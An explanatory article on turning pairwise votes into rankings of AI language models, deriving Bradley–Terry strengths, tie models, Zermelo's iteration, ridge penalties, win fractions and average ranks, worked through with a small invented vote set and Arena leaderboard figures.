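# Ranking several AI systems from pairwise votes: Bradley–Terry strengths, bootstrap intervals, average ranks and win fractions

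## From pairwise votes to a ranking

Pairwise evaluation compares AI systems, most often language models (programs that write text in reply to a prompt). A judge sees two systems' outputs for the same prompt and votes for the better one or for a tie. Evaluators collect votes on many pairs and turn them into a ranking, usually using Bradley–Terry strengths, average ranks or win fractions. These measures can rank the same systems differently, and all of them have sampling error.

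The best-known list of this kind comes from Arena, a public website that university researchers launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. On 18 November 2026, Arena (2026) counted 9,191,536 votes on 422 models in its text ranking. A few days later, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news site, ranked two Google models at the top: Gemini 4 Carbon with 1527 ±10 points from 4,262 votes, then Gemini 4 Argon with 1520 ±5 from 27,193. The method used to turn votes into scores determines what a point means and whether a seven-point lead matters.

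### Why votes, and whose

Many prompts have no single right answer, and a program that grades replies to them is very hard to write, as Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) argued in *Chatbot Arena* when they opened the site. People could grade the replies from 1 to 10 instead, but a consistent grading standard is difficult to set across a large crowd, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena*, the fullest account of the site's methods. One reader might give a 6 to a reply that another would give an 8, so a system's mean grade would depend partly on which readers graded it. Comparing two replies removes much of this problem, because a strict judge is strict with both.

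The drawback of pairwise votes is that they don't show how good either answer was. A system can win all its votes and still be poor at the task if the others are worse.

Arena's judges are unpaid visitors to the site. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types any prompt, reads two anonymous replies, votes, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site draws new models after each vote. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast while the models' names are visible do not count towards the ranking. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

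Other evaluators recruit their judges. NVIDIA runs an arena where annotators compare the outputs of two randomly chosen models, for example on a question about a driving clip. Experts and paid crowd workers have done similar work for years, and since 2023 the judge has often been a language model. Zheng and colleagues, for example, list an earlier evaluation of their own model, Vicuna, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. The ranking is calculated the same way whoever votes, but it describes the preferences of those particular voters. The evidence for relying on crowds is fairly good, since Chiang and colleagues found that Arena's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

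### Ties, and votes against both

A judge may have no preference. Arena's interface has offered two buttons for this, "tie" and "both are bad", which let judges distinguish two excellent replies from two useless ones. NVIDIA's annotators use a finer scale, with a strong or mild preference either way or a tie, and can also mark both outputs as bad or skip the match.

Rating calculations tend to treat "tie" and "both are bad" votes the same way. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a participant quoted rating code from the early leaderboard that gave each model 0.5 for either vote. A proposal in the thread would have preserved the difference by counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence over both models.

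The half-win rule scores a tie as half a win and half a loss for each system. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, adopted it for the leaderboard in its update *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The rule affects many votes because ties are common. The leader of the text ranking had 4,273 votes in Arena's table with ties and 3,309 in the version without them, so about 23% of its votes were ties. For the runner-up, the figure was 24%.

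Leaving out ties also widens the spread of scores. With ties included, the leader scored 1526 points and the 310th-placed system, a Meta model under the Llama 3 licence, scored 1277. Without ties, they kept their ranks but scored 1550 and 1194, so the gap grew from 249 points to 356. This is expected under the half-win rule, because a tie between a strong system and a weak one counts as an even result and pulls their scores together.

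### The table of counts and the schedule

For many purposes, the votes can be summarized in a table with one row for each pair of systems, giving one system's wins, ties and losses against the other. The row totals are called the schedule and show how often each pair was compared. A schedule is balanced if every pair was compared equally often.

Large evaluations seldom compare every pair of models equally often. Arena's 422 models form 88,831 possible pairs, and its nine million votes would come to about 103 per pair if they were spread evenly, but they are not. In the site's first week, Zheng and colleagues began by pairing models that they expected to be well matched, then switched to uniform sampling, and added one model near the end. By 2024 the operators were steering votes towards pairs of similar quality, where the order was least certain. Arena now draws public models with roughly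 equal probability but favours new and leading ones, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena corrects for the uneven sampling by giving more weight to votes on rarely drawn pairs.

Reweighting cannot supply votes for two models that were never compared, which can happen when one is retired before the other is added. The site stopped offering the March 2023 version of GPT-4 that summer, and in December its score was 1201, compared with 1152 for the version that replaced it. Users might have preferred the older version, but LMSYS also considered that the pool of voters had changed, or that the comparison was unfair because the older version had never been compared with the models added after July. LMSYS put the older version back online to find out, and its win rates were holding up after 1,000 new votes.

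The votes don't have to cover every pair of systems. But *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistics, explains that a global ranking requires a connected set of comparisons, in which some chain of pairs links every system to every other. If half the systems were compared only with each other, no vote would show how they compare with the rest.

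### The logistic curve and the Elo scale

To compare systems that seldom or never met, one needs an assumption about how results in different pairs hang together. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one. Each system *i* has a strength θ*ᵢ*, and the probability that *i* beats *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*))

This is the logistic curve. It is S-shaped, passes through one half where the strengths are equal, and flattens towards 1 as the lead grows. The difference between two strengths is the logarithm of the odds that one system beats the other. Adding the same constant to every strength does not change the predictions, so only differences between strengths are meaningful.

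Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and add a constant to get convenient numbers. The result is the Elo scale, on which a system with rating *Rᵢ* beats one with rating *Rⱼ* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*Rⱼ* − *Rᵢ*)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 91%. Under the half-win rule, the expected score is the chance of an outright win plus half the chance of a tie. A lead of 100 points means 64%. The seven points between the two Gemini models mean 51%, which is close to a coin toss even if the gap is real.

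The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 for tournaments and called its parameters *Spielstärken* (playing strengths). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which have been in use for more than sixty years, are based on the same curve. An Elo rating changes after each game according to the gap between the predicted and actual results.

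Rankings of language models first used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Researchers at Anthropic used them in 2022, and the practice spread after May 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published the first Arena leaderboard, with nine models and 4,700 votes. In December 2023 LMSYS replaced these sequential ratings with a batch fit of the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates all the strengths from all the votes at once. LMSYS reasoned that most language models stay fixed, unlike chess players, who improve or decline, and that the operators already have the full record of votes.

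The assumption limits which win probabilities the model can represent. Among *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 win probabilities, and the model has *n* − 1 free parameters to fit them. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as a clear example of failure. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results.

### Intervals and coverage

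Another week of voting would have produced slightly different scores. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. The interval is 1517 to 1537 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1515 to 1525 for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon's is twice as wide because it had far fewer votes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 84,188 votes, had an interval of only ±3. The two Gemini intervals overlap heavily, so IT之家 tells its readers to treat differences within the margin of error as ties. Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst positions that the intervals allow.

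How far to trust an interval depends on its coverage, which is how often intervals built the same way would contain the true value if one repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh votes. A 95% procedure should produce an interval that contains the true value in at least 95 of every 100 repetitions. Nobody can tell from a single interval alone whether it does. A procedure labeled 95% may also cover less, for instance because it treats votes as independent when they are not.

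Chiang and colleagues define the "true value" as the score that the entire population of votes would give, by default with every pair of models equally likely to be compared. An interval for that score accounts for chance in which votes were sampled, but not for any difference between what Arena's visitors want and what the people who will use the model want.

### Three summaries of the same votes

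The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a number, called its strength. The logistic curve converts the difference between two systems' strengths into the probability that one beats the other, and the model uses the strengths whose probabilities best fit all the votes together. These strengths can be used to estimate how likely one system is to beat another even if no one has voted on that pair.

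The win fraction is the share of a system's comparisons that it won, under a stated rule for ties. It is calculated without a model of the voting and isn't adjusted for the strength of the opponents the system faced, so facing mostly weak opponents inflates it.

A system's average rank is its mean position over the prompts. Tied systems share the mean of the positions they occupy, so two systems tied for first each get 1.5. Calculating average ranks requires a full ranking of the systems on every prompt. Arena's votes do not provide one, since each vote compares only two systems, usually on a prompt that no other pair received.

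### A small set of invented votes

A reader can work out all three summaries by hand from twenty invented prompts. Systems A, B and C answer each prompt, and a judge puts the three answers in order, with ties allowed. Each order gives three pairwise votes. For example, if B comes first and A and C tie, then B beats A, B beats C, and the vote between A and C is a tie.

| Order on the prompt | Prompts | A against B | A against C | B against C |
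|---|---|---|---|---|
| B first, A and C tied | 6 | B wins | tie | B wins |
| A and C tied first, B last | 6 | A wins | tie | C wins |
| A first, B and C tied | 2 | A wins | A wins | tie |
| A, C, B | 2 | A wins | A wins | C wins |
| C first, A and B tied | 1 | tie | C wins | C wins |
| A and B tied first, C last | 1 | tie | A wins | B wins |
| B, A, C | 1 | B wins | A wins | B wins |
| C, A, B | 1 | A wins | C wins | C wins |

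Adding up a column gives one row of the table of counts. A beats B on 6 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 11 prompts, ties with it on 1 + 1 = 2, and loses on 6 + 1 = 7. The other two columns work the same way.

| Pair | Wins | Ties | Losses | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 11 | 2 | 7 | 20 |
| A against C | 6 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| B against C | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The schedule is balanced, with 20 votes for each pair and 60 in all. Sixteen votes are ties, a share close to Arena's, but 12 of those are between A and C. B ties in only 4 of its 40 votes. It is alone in first place on seven prompts and alone in last place on nine.

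The three votes from each prompt are also linked. For example, both A and C have a loss on each of the six prompts in the top row of the first table, but the table of counts doesn't show which votes came from the same prompt. The counts are still enough to compute strengths and win fractions.

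## Deriving Bradley–Terry strengths when some votes are ties

A Bradley–Terry fit uses the table of counts to find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The derivation is easiest to follow when every vote has a winner, and including ties then requires only one change.

### The likelihood and its equations

Write *pᵢⱼ* for the probability that system *i* beats system *j*, which the logistic curve gives from the difference θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*. Let *wᵢⱼ* be the number of votes that *i* won against *j*, and *nᵢⱼ* the number of votes on the pair. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single votes. Statisticians call this product, seen as a function of the strengths, the likelihood. Its logarithm turns the product into a sum:

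ℓ(θ) = Σ over pairs [ *wᵢⱼ* ln *pᵢⱼ* + *wⱼᵢ* ln *pⱼᵢ* ]

To find the maximum, raise θ*ᵢ* slightly and see how ℓ changes. On the logistic curve, ln *pᵢⱼ* rises at the rate 1 − *pᵢⱼ*, and ln *pⱼᵢ* falls at the rate *pᵢⱼ*. The votes between *i* and *j* therefore contribute

*wᵢⱼ*(1 − *pᵢⱼ*) − *wⱼᵢ* *pᵢⱼ* = *wᵢⱼ* − *nᵢⱼ* *pᵢⱼ*

At the maximum these contributions add up to zero for each system:

Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ* = Σ*ⱼ* *nᵢⱼ* *pᵢⱼ*

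The left side is the number of votes that *i* won, and the right side is the number it should win on average, given its opponents and how often it met them. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) likewise states that a sports team's observed wins equal its expected wins. This equality applies to each system's total, so the fit need not reproduce the result of any particular pair.

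There is one equation per system, but one of them is redundant because the systems' wins must add up to the number of votes. The remaining *n* − 1 independent equations determine the differences between the *n* strengths but not the arbitrary constant, which analysts fix by convention. LMSYS set one model's strength to zero. Another common choice is to make the strengths add up to zero. A lead of 50 points is the same under every convention, but a leaderboard score of 1500 can't be interpreted without knowing which one the publisher used.

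### Ties as half-wins

The half-win rule replaces the wins *wᵢⱼ* with the points *sᵢⱼ* = *wᵢⱼ* + ½*tᵢⱼ*, where *tᵢⱼ* is the number of ties. The derivation is otherwise unchanged, and the fitted strengths make each system's expected points equal its observed points. A tie adds ½ ln *pᵢⱼ* + ½ ln(1 − *pᵢⱼ*) to the log-likelihood. This sum is largest at *pᵢⱼ* = ½, so ties pull scores together.

In the invented votes, A has 11 + 1 = 12 points against B and 6 + 6 = 12 against C, for a total of 24. C has 8 points against A and 11 against B, for 19. B has 8 against A and 9 against C, for 17.

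Counting a tie as half a win does not strictly fit the Bradley–Terry model, which allows only a win or a loss. Butler and Whelan note this, but add that the rule can work well if the goal is to estimate strengths rather than probabilities. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, a paper on chess results, gives a model that does allow ties. Suppose each vote consists of two hidden, independent comparisons, each of which *i* wins with probability *p*. Two wins count as a win, one win and one loss as a tie, and two losses as a loss, with probabilities *p*², 2*p*(1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)². The log-likelihood is then twice the half-win log-likelihood plus a constant, so both have their maximum at the same strengths.

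Taken literally, the construction implies that equal systems tie half the time, but the leading models on Arena tie in roughly a quarter of their votes. The strengths can still be useful, but the fitted *p* is better read as an expected score than as a chance of winning. For A against C, *p* is 0.584, although A won only 6 of the 20 votes.

### Zermelo's iteration

The equations have no general closed-form solution, so a computer solves them by repeated correction. Zermelo's own method is short enough to do by hand. Put π*ᵢ* = e^θ*ᵢ*, so that *pᵢⱼ* = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*), and the equation for system *i* becomes

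π*ᵢ* = (points of *i*) / Σ*ⱼ* [ *nᵢⱼ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*) ]

The unknown appears on both sides. Zermelo's iteration treats the right side as a recipe:

1. Set every π to 1.
2. Work out the right side for each system with the current values.
3. Replace the old values by the results, and repeat until they stop changing.
4. Take logarithms to get the strengths.

In the first pass on the invented votes, each denominator is 20/2 + 20/2 = 20. A's new value is 24/20 = 1.2, C's is 0.95 and B's is 0.85. In the second pass, A's denominator is 20/(1.2 + 0.85) + 20/(1.2 + 0.95) = 19.06, and its value rises to 1.259.

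| Pass | π of A | π of C | π of B | A's lead over C | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 0.950 | 0.850 | 0.234 | 0.345 |
| 2 | 1.259 | 0.931 | 0.815 | 0.302 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 1.278 | 0.923 | 0.806 | 0.326 | 0.462 |
| 8 | 1.288 | 0.918 | 0.802 | 0.338 | 0.474 |

Each lead in the table is a difference in strength, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between two π values. Multiplying the leads by 173.7 converts them to Elo points, so A is 59 points above C and 82 above B.

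We can check A's equation by converting its two leads back into expected scores. Against B, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^−0.474) = 0.6163 per vote, or 12.33 points over 20 votes. Against C, it is 1/(1 + e^−0.338) = 0.5837 per vote, or 11.67 points. The total of 24.00 matches A's actual score, but A took 12 points from each opponent, so the fit is about a third of a point too high against B and a third too low against C.

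Zermelo's method is safe but can be slow. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) summarises the classical guarantee: whenever a finite estimate exists, the iteration reaches it from any positive starting values, and the likelihood rises along the way. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation so that wins and losses stay separate:

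π*ᵢ* ← Σ*ⱼ* [ *sᵢⱼ* π*ⱼ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*) ] / Σ*ⱼ* [ *sⱼᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*) ]

On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's version needed about 1,270 passes on average and Newman's needed 12. Newman updated the players one at a time, using each new value immediately. Fang and colleagues report that updating all the values at once instead can make the faster version diverge when almost all the comparisons are between two groups. On the invented votes, one pass of Newman's version, in the order A, B, C, already gives leads of 0.355 and 0.508.

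The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression, so standard software can fit it. Each vote is a row with +1 for one system, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. A tie becomes two rows of half weight, one counting as a win for each system.

### Giving ties their own probability

The alternative to splitting ties is to model them. Two standard extensions of Bradley–Terry, both from around 1970, each add one parameter for how common ties are overall.

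The model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 starts from the idea that a judge cannot see small differences. On each vote, the judge perceives the gap between the two systems with some random error. If the perceived gap is smaller than a threshold η, the judge votes for a tie. With κ = e^η, the probabilities are

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + κπ*ⱼ*)

P(tie) = (κ² − 1) π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ* / [ (π*ᵢ* + κπ*ⱼ*)(κπ*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*) ]

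When κ = 1, the threshold is zero, ties have probability zero, and the model reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry. Two equally strong systems tie with probability (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), so at κ = 2 they tie in a third of their votes.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 makes the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ* + ν√(π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*))

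P(tie) = ν√(π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*) / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ* + ν√(π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*))

Setting ν = 0 removes the ties. Two equal systems tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), so a third of their votes are ties when ν = 1. Papers define ν differently, so the convention needs checking before values are compared. Newman writes 2ν where most others write ν, which makes ν the odds of a tie between equal systems.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that both models make ties more likely between systems of similar strength. The models differ in how fast the tie probability falls as the gap in strength grows. Fitted to the invented votes, both give equally strong systems a tie probability of about 27%. If one π is ten times the other, the probability falls to 18% under Davidson's model and 10% under Rao and Kupper's.

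The assumption is plausible, but systems can tie for reasons other than being close in strength. Two systems may tie often because they give nearly identical answers, while two others of equal strength rarely tie because their styles differ. The invented votes show such a difference between pairs. Davidson's model predicts between five and six ties for every pair, but A and C tied 12 times and the other pairs tied twice each. Butler and Whelan describe an extension with a separate tie parameter for each competitor, which could give B a low value here. How well such models match real votes is a question for the reanalyses.

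There is also the option of throwing the ties away and fitting the remaining wins and losses. The four treatments give these leads for A:

| Treatment of ties | Over C | Over B | Over C, Elo scale | Over B, Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-win rule | 0.338 | 0.474 | 59 | 82 |
| Ties dropped | 0.608 | 0.648 | 106 | 113 |
| Davidson | 0.466 | 0.652 | 81 | 113 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.322 | 0.539 | 56 | 94 |

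The order is A, C, B every time, but the sizes of the leads change. Dropping ties nearly doubles A's lead over C, because the remaining votes between them split 6–2. It also leaves the three pairs with unequal numbers of votes (18, 8 and 18, down from 20 each).

These strengths disagree mostly because they measure different things. Under the half-win rule, a difference in strength is the log-odds of the expected score. In Davidson's model, it is the log-odds of winning given that the vote is not a tie. In an example from Edwards, one player beats another by 48 points to 24 without any ties, while a second pair reaches the same score through 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 ties. The half-win rule gives odds of 2 to 1 for both pairs. Davidson's model gives 2 to 1 for the first pair but 4 to 1 for the second, because the winner won four games for every one it lost. On the Elo scale, odds of 2 to 1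 are a gap of 120 points, and odds of 4 to 1 are a gap of 241.

When two players have met only each other, Davidson's estimate of the gap between them ignores their ties. Edwards considers this a flaw, following an older objection by the statistician H. A. David. Many people would take a long run of ties as evidence that the players are close, and the half-win rule treats it that way. But the odds in decisive votes are also a sensible measure, and they suit someone who wants to predict which system wins when a judge has a preference. A 100-point lead on a leaderboard that splits ties is not comparable to a 100-point lead on one that drops them.

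If Davidson's model is true, dropping the ties still estimates the same strengths, but from less data. With three or more systems, Davidson's fit also uses the ties to estimate strengths, because all pairs share one tie parameter and the equations link the pairs through each system's points. This is why A and C end up closer in his fit than in the fit without ties. Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties overstates the gaps between systems, because the odds in decisive votes are more lopsided than the ratio of the π values.

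The half-win rule suits a plain ranking because it needs no extra parameter and makes no assumption about which pairs tie most. A tie model is needed to predict how often two systems will tie or to give the probability of an outright win.

### When a finite estimate exists

Suppose one system has won all 20 of its votes against another. The equation requires 20 expected points from 20 votes, so the expected score per vote must be 1. No finite lead on the logistic curve gives that score, and a larger lead always makes the record more probable.

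L. R. Ford gave the general condition in 1957. A finite estimate exists exactly when, however the systems are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every system to every other system. This is stricter than requiring the comparisons to be connected, because a connected schedule can still have one-sided results.

The estimated gap between two systems can be infinite even when every system has both won and lost. Butler and Whelan give an example with four teams. Teams *a* and *b* beat each other once, as do *c* and *d*, and in the only other game *a* beats *c*. The estimated gap between the two pairs is then infinite, so the fit gives *b* a probability of 1 of beating *d*, although they never played and the only evidence is the game between *a* and *c*.

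Under the half-win rule, a tie counts as half a win for each system, which makes the infinite estimate finite. If *a* and *c* played again and tied, *a* would have 1½ points to *c*'s ½. The estimated odds would be 3 to 1, a lead of 191 Elo points. This estimate would still rest on only two games, and without *c*'s half-point it would be infinite.

Ties affect the estimates less predictably in Davidson's model. If one system has one win, no losses and four ties against another, the half-win rule gives 3 points to 2, a modest gap of 70 Elo points. Davidson's model estimates an infinite gap because the only decisive vote went one way. In a second example, Edwards adds an opponent that the first system beat three times and lost to twice, without ties. These results give the shared tie parameter a moderate value, and the first system's estimated odds become a finite 2 to 1 against each opponent.

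A ridge penalty guarantees a finite answer for any record. One subtracts (λ/2) Σ θ*ᵢ*² from the log-likelihood, where λ is a positive number chosen by the analyst, and keeps the sum of the strengths at zero. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, use this method to rank 12 language models from 2,038 votes on complete data analyses. They explain that it stabilises the estimates for models with few comparisons or very one-sided records. The estimating equation becomes

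points of *i* − expected points of *i* = λθ*ᵢ*

With the penalty, a strong system has slightly more points than expected from its fitted strength, and a weak one has slightly fewer, so all the strengths move towards zero. With λ = 1, A's leads in the invented votes shrink from 59 and 82 Elo points to 55 and 77. If there were ten times as many votes in the same proportions, the same penalty would hardly change the leads.

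For an unbeaten system, though, the votes show only that the lead is large, and its size depends almost entirely on the penalty. With a 20–0 record between two systems, λ = 1 gives a lead of about 460 Elo points and λ = 0.1 gives about 780. If two groups of systems never met, the penalty centres each group on zero, so the ranking across the groups is an artefact of the penalty. A published table should therefore include the penalty used and mark any unbeaten system.

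Newman describes a related method that is easier to picture, which gives every player two imaginary games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. This corresponds to a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on each player's chance of beating the average player. It also connects every player to every other.

### When no strengths fit every pair

The logistic curve is a strong assumption because, among three systems, the scores for two pairs determine the score for the third, as *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains. If A scores 60% against B, and B scores 60% against C, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A must score 69% against C. A real score of 60% would violate the model, though it would not seem paradoxical. The model also implies a weaker rule, which *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the field,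 calls strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, A's score against C must be at least as high as the higher of the other two scores.

The invented votes don't quite fit the model. A scored 60% against both B and C, which would make B and C equal, but C scored 55% against B. With 20 votes per pair, chance could easily account for that. The misfit of a third of a point found earlier comes from A doing slightly better than the fit predicts against C, C against B, and B against A. The misfits have to form a circle like this because the fit matches each system's total exactly, so a system that does better than predicted against one opponent must do equally worse against the other.

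The misfit is large when the votes form a real cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of votes. No strengths can reproduce this pattern, but the fit still returns an answer. If each pair has the same number of votes, the fitted strengths are all equal, which predicts an even split for every pair instead of the actual two-to-one split.

Butler and Whelan give a smaller example with ties, fitted with Davidson's model. Three teams each play the others four times. Team *a* beats *c* four times, *b* beats *a* once with three ties, and *c* beats *b* twice with two ties. The fitted model gives *a* a 46% chance of beating *b* and a 13% chance of losing, although *b* won the only decisive game between them. It also makes *b* the favourite against *c*, even though *c* won both of their decisive games. Team *a* ranks first because of its four wins over *c*, which the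 ranking alone does not show.

What does such a fit estimate, if there are no true strengths to find? LMSYS's answer is to define the target by the calculation itself. Let *mᵢⱼ* be the real average score of *i* against *j*, and *qᵢⱼ* the share of all votes that go to the pair. With more and more votes, the fitted strengths approach those that minimise

Σ over pairs *qᵢⱼ* [ −*mᵢⱼ* ln *pᵢⱼ* − (1 − *mᵢⱼ*) ln(1 − *pᵢⱼ*) ]

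This quantity is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the probabilities *p* predict the votes. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes the result as the best transitive approximation to the truth. It is best only among logistic approximations and for the given mix of pairs. The standard errors also need adjusting when the model is false.

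The schedule affects the fit through the shares *qᵢⱼ*. If some set of strengths gives *pᵢⱼ* = *mᵢⱼ* for every pair, it is the minimum whatever the shares are, and the schedule affects only the precision. If no such set exists, the fitted probabilities have smaller errors on the pairs with more votes.

The cycle shows how much this can matter. Suppose the pair A and B gets 90 votes and the other two pairs get 30 each, with the same two-thirds results as before. A then has 60 + 10 = 70 points from 120 votes, B has 30 + 20 = 50 from 120, and C has 30 from 60. The fit puts A first, 67 Elo points above B, with C halfway between them. If B and C got the 90 votes instead, B would come first and C last, and if C and A got them, C would come first. The judges' preferences are the same in all three cases, so the winner depends on which pair gets the most votes.

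The extra weight that LMSYS gives to votes on rarely drawn pairs removes this dependence. Each vote has a weight of 1/*P*, where *P* is the probability that the site would draw that pair. The weighted equations are

Σ*ⱼ* (*sᵢⱼ* − *nᵢⱼ* *pᵢⱼ*) / *Pᵢⱼ* = 0

A pair drawn three times as often gets about three times as many votes, each with a third of the weight, so on average every pair counts equally. In the example, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so each vote on A and B has a weight of 1.67 and each of the other votes has a weight of 5. Every pair then has a total weight of 150. Each system has half of the available points, so the three are level again, as on a balanced schedule.

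Weighting makes the estimates less precise because a few votes on a rarely drawn pair can have a large influence, and if those votes happen to be unusual, they will change the ranking. When the logistic model fits well, the unweighted method estimates the same strengths more precisely. Weighting is worth the loss of precision when the model fits badly and the pairs are drawn unevenly.

Even when every pair is weighted equally, the ranking also depends on which systems are included, and developers can change that. If a second copy of C is added to the cycle and every pair is compared equally often, B has two opponents that it usually beats, and A has two that it usually loses to. Out of three possible points per round, B is expected to get 1.67, each copy of C 1.5 and A 1.33. B then leads A by 58 Elo points, although A still wins two out of three votes against B.

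## Deriving win fractions and average ranks, and when they must agree with Bradley–Terry

The only decision in computing a win fraction is what to do with ties. On the invented votes, that decision changes the ranking.

### Three rules for ties

Let *W*, *T* and *L* be a system's total wins, ties and losses against all opponents. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win fraction of (*W* + ½*T*) / (*W* + *T* + *L*). Counting ties as non-wins gives *W* / (*W* + *T* + *L*), and dropping them gives *W* / (*W* + *L*).

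| System | Wins | Ties | Losses | Half-win rule | Ties as non-wins | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0.600 | 0.425 | 0.654 |
| C | 12 | 14 | 14 | 0.475 | 0.300 | 0.462 |
| B | 15 | 4 | 21 | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.417 |

A leads under every rule, but B passes C when ties count as non-wins. Each system then loses the half win it would get for each tie under the half-win rule. C tied 14 of its 40 votes, so its win fraction drops by 0.175, while B tied 4 and drops by 0.050. Twelve of C's ties were with A, so C falls behind B largely because it often tied with the strongest system. Without A, only the votes between B and C would remain, and C would lead under all three rules because it won those 10–8.

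Counting ties as non-wins also makes win fractions easy to misread. A's 0.425 looks like a losing record, although A won 17 votes and lost only 9. If ties count as half a win and every system has the same number of votes, the win fractions average 0.5 across systems, so a system above 0.5 did better than average.

The half-win fraction is related to the fraction without ties. If a share *t* of a system's votes are ties, then

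half-win fraction = (1 − *t*) × (fraction with ties dropped) + ½*t*

Ties therefore pull the half-win fraction towards 0.5. A system that wins 65% of its decisive votes but ties half the time gets 0.575, so it ranks below a system that wins 60% and never ties.

### Average ranks

On the six prompts where B comes first and A and C tie, B gets position 1 and the other two get 2.5 each. Over all twenty prompts, the positions add up to 36 for A, 41 for C and 43 for B. Dividing by 20 gives average ranks of 1.80, 2.05 and 2.15, where lower is better.

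These ranks are the half-win fractions on another scale. Suppose the judge ranks all *k* systems on every prompt. On one prompt, let *b* systems finish above system *i* and *t* others tie with it.

1. The tied group occupies positions *b* + 1 to *b* + *t* + 1, so *i* gets their mean, 1 + *b* + *t*/2.
2. The prompt gives *i* a total of *k* − 1 votes, of which it loses *b* and ties *t*. It therefore scores *k* − 1 − *b* − *t*/2 points.
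3. Position and points always add up to *k*.

If *f* is the half-win fraction, *i* scores (*k* − 1)*f* points per prompt on average. It follows that

average rank = *k* − (*k* − 1)*f* = 1 + (*k* − 1)(1 − *f*)

For A, this is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.80. The identity is exact and requires no assumptions about the judges or the systems.

Other ways of placing tied systems correspond to other tie rules. If tied systems all take the best position in their group, the average rank is 1 plus the number of losses per prompt, so a tie counts as a win. If they all take the worst position, the average rank is *k* minus the number of wins per prompt, so a tie counts as a loss. With the worst position, the averages are 2.15 for A, 2.25 for B and 2.40 for C, which puts B ahead of C again. A published average rank is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluators state how they placed tied systems.

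An average rank is also different from a place in the final list. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) defines a model's true rank as 1 plus the number of models with a higher true score. That rank is a single position for the whole evaluation and does not show whether the model usually finished there.

### Why a balanced schedule forces agreement

A Bradley–Terry fit makes each system's expected points equal its actual points. Suppose that every pair has *n* votes and that system *i* has *sᵢ* points, with ties as half-wins. Then *sᵢ* is *n* times the sum of *pᵢⱼ* over the other systems. Now add an imaginary comparison of *i* with itself, for which the logistic curve gives ½:

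*sᵢ*/*n* + ½ = Σ over all *j* of 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*))

With this addition, the sum runs over the same *k* strengths for every system. The right side is therefore the same function of θ*ᵢ* for all systems, and it rises with θ*ᵢ*. So a system with more points must have a greater strength, and systems with equal points must have equal strengths.

All the systems have the same number of votes, so ordering them by points is the same as ordering them by half-win fraction. If the votes come from complete rankings of the systems on every prompt, the average ranks give that order too.

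The proof requires finite strengths. It still holds with a ridge penalty, because the penalty adds a term to the right side that also rises with θ*ᵢ*. Davidson's tie model gives the same order because its equations also match expected to observed points, as Butler and Whelan note, and its expected points rise with strength. Dropping ties removes the guarantee because it usually leaves some pairs with more votes than others.

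The distances between systems can still look very different, because win fractions compress the gaps between the best systems relative to Bradley–Terry strengths. Against a single opponent, a rise in the win fraction from 50% to 59% corresponds to 63 Elo points, while a rise from 90% to 99% corresponds to 417.

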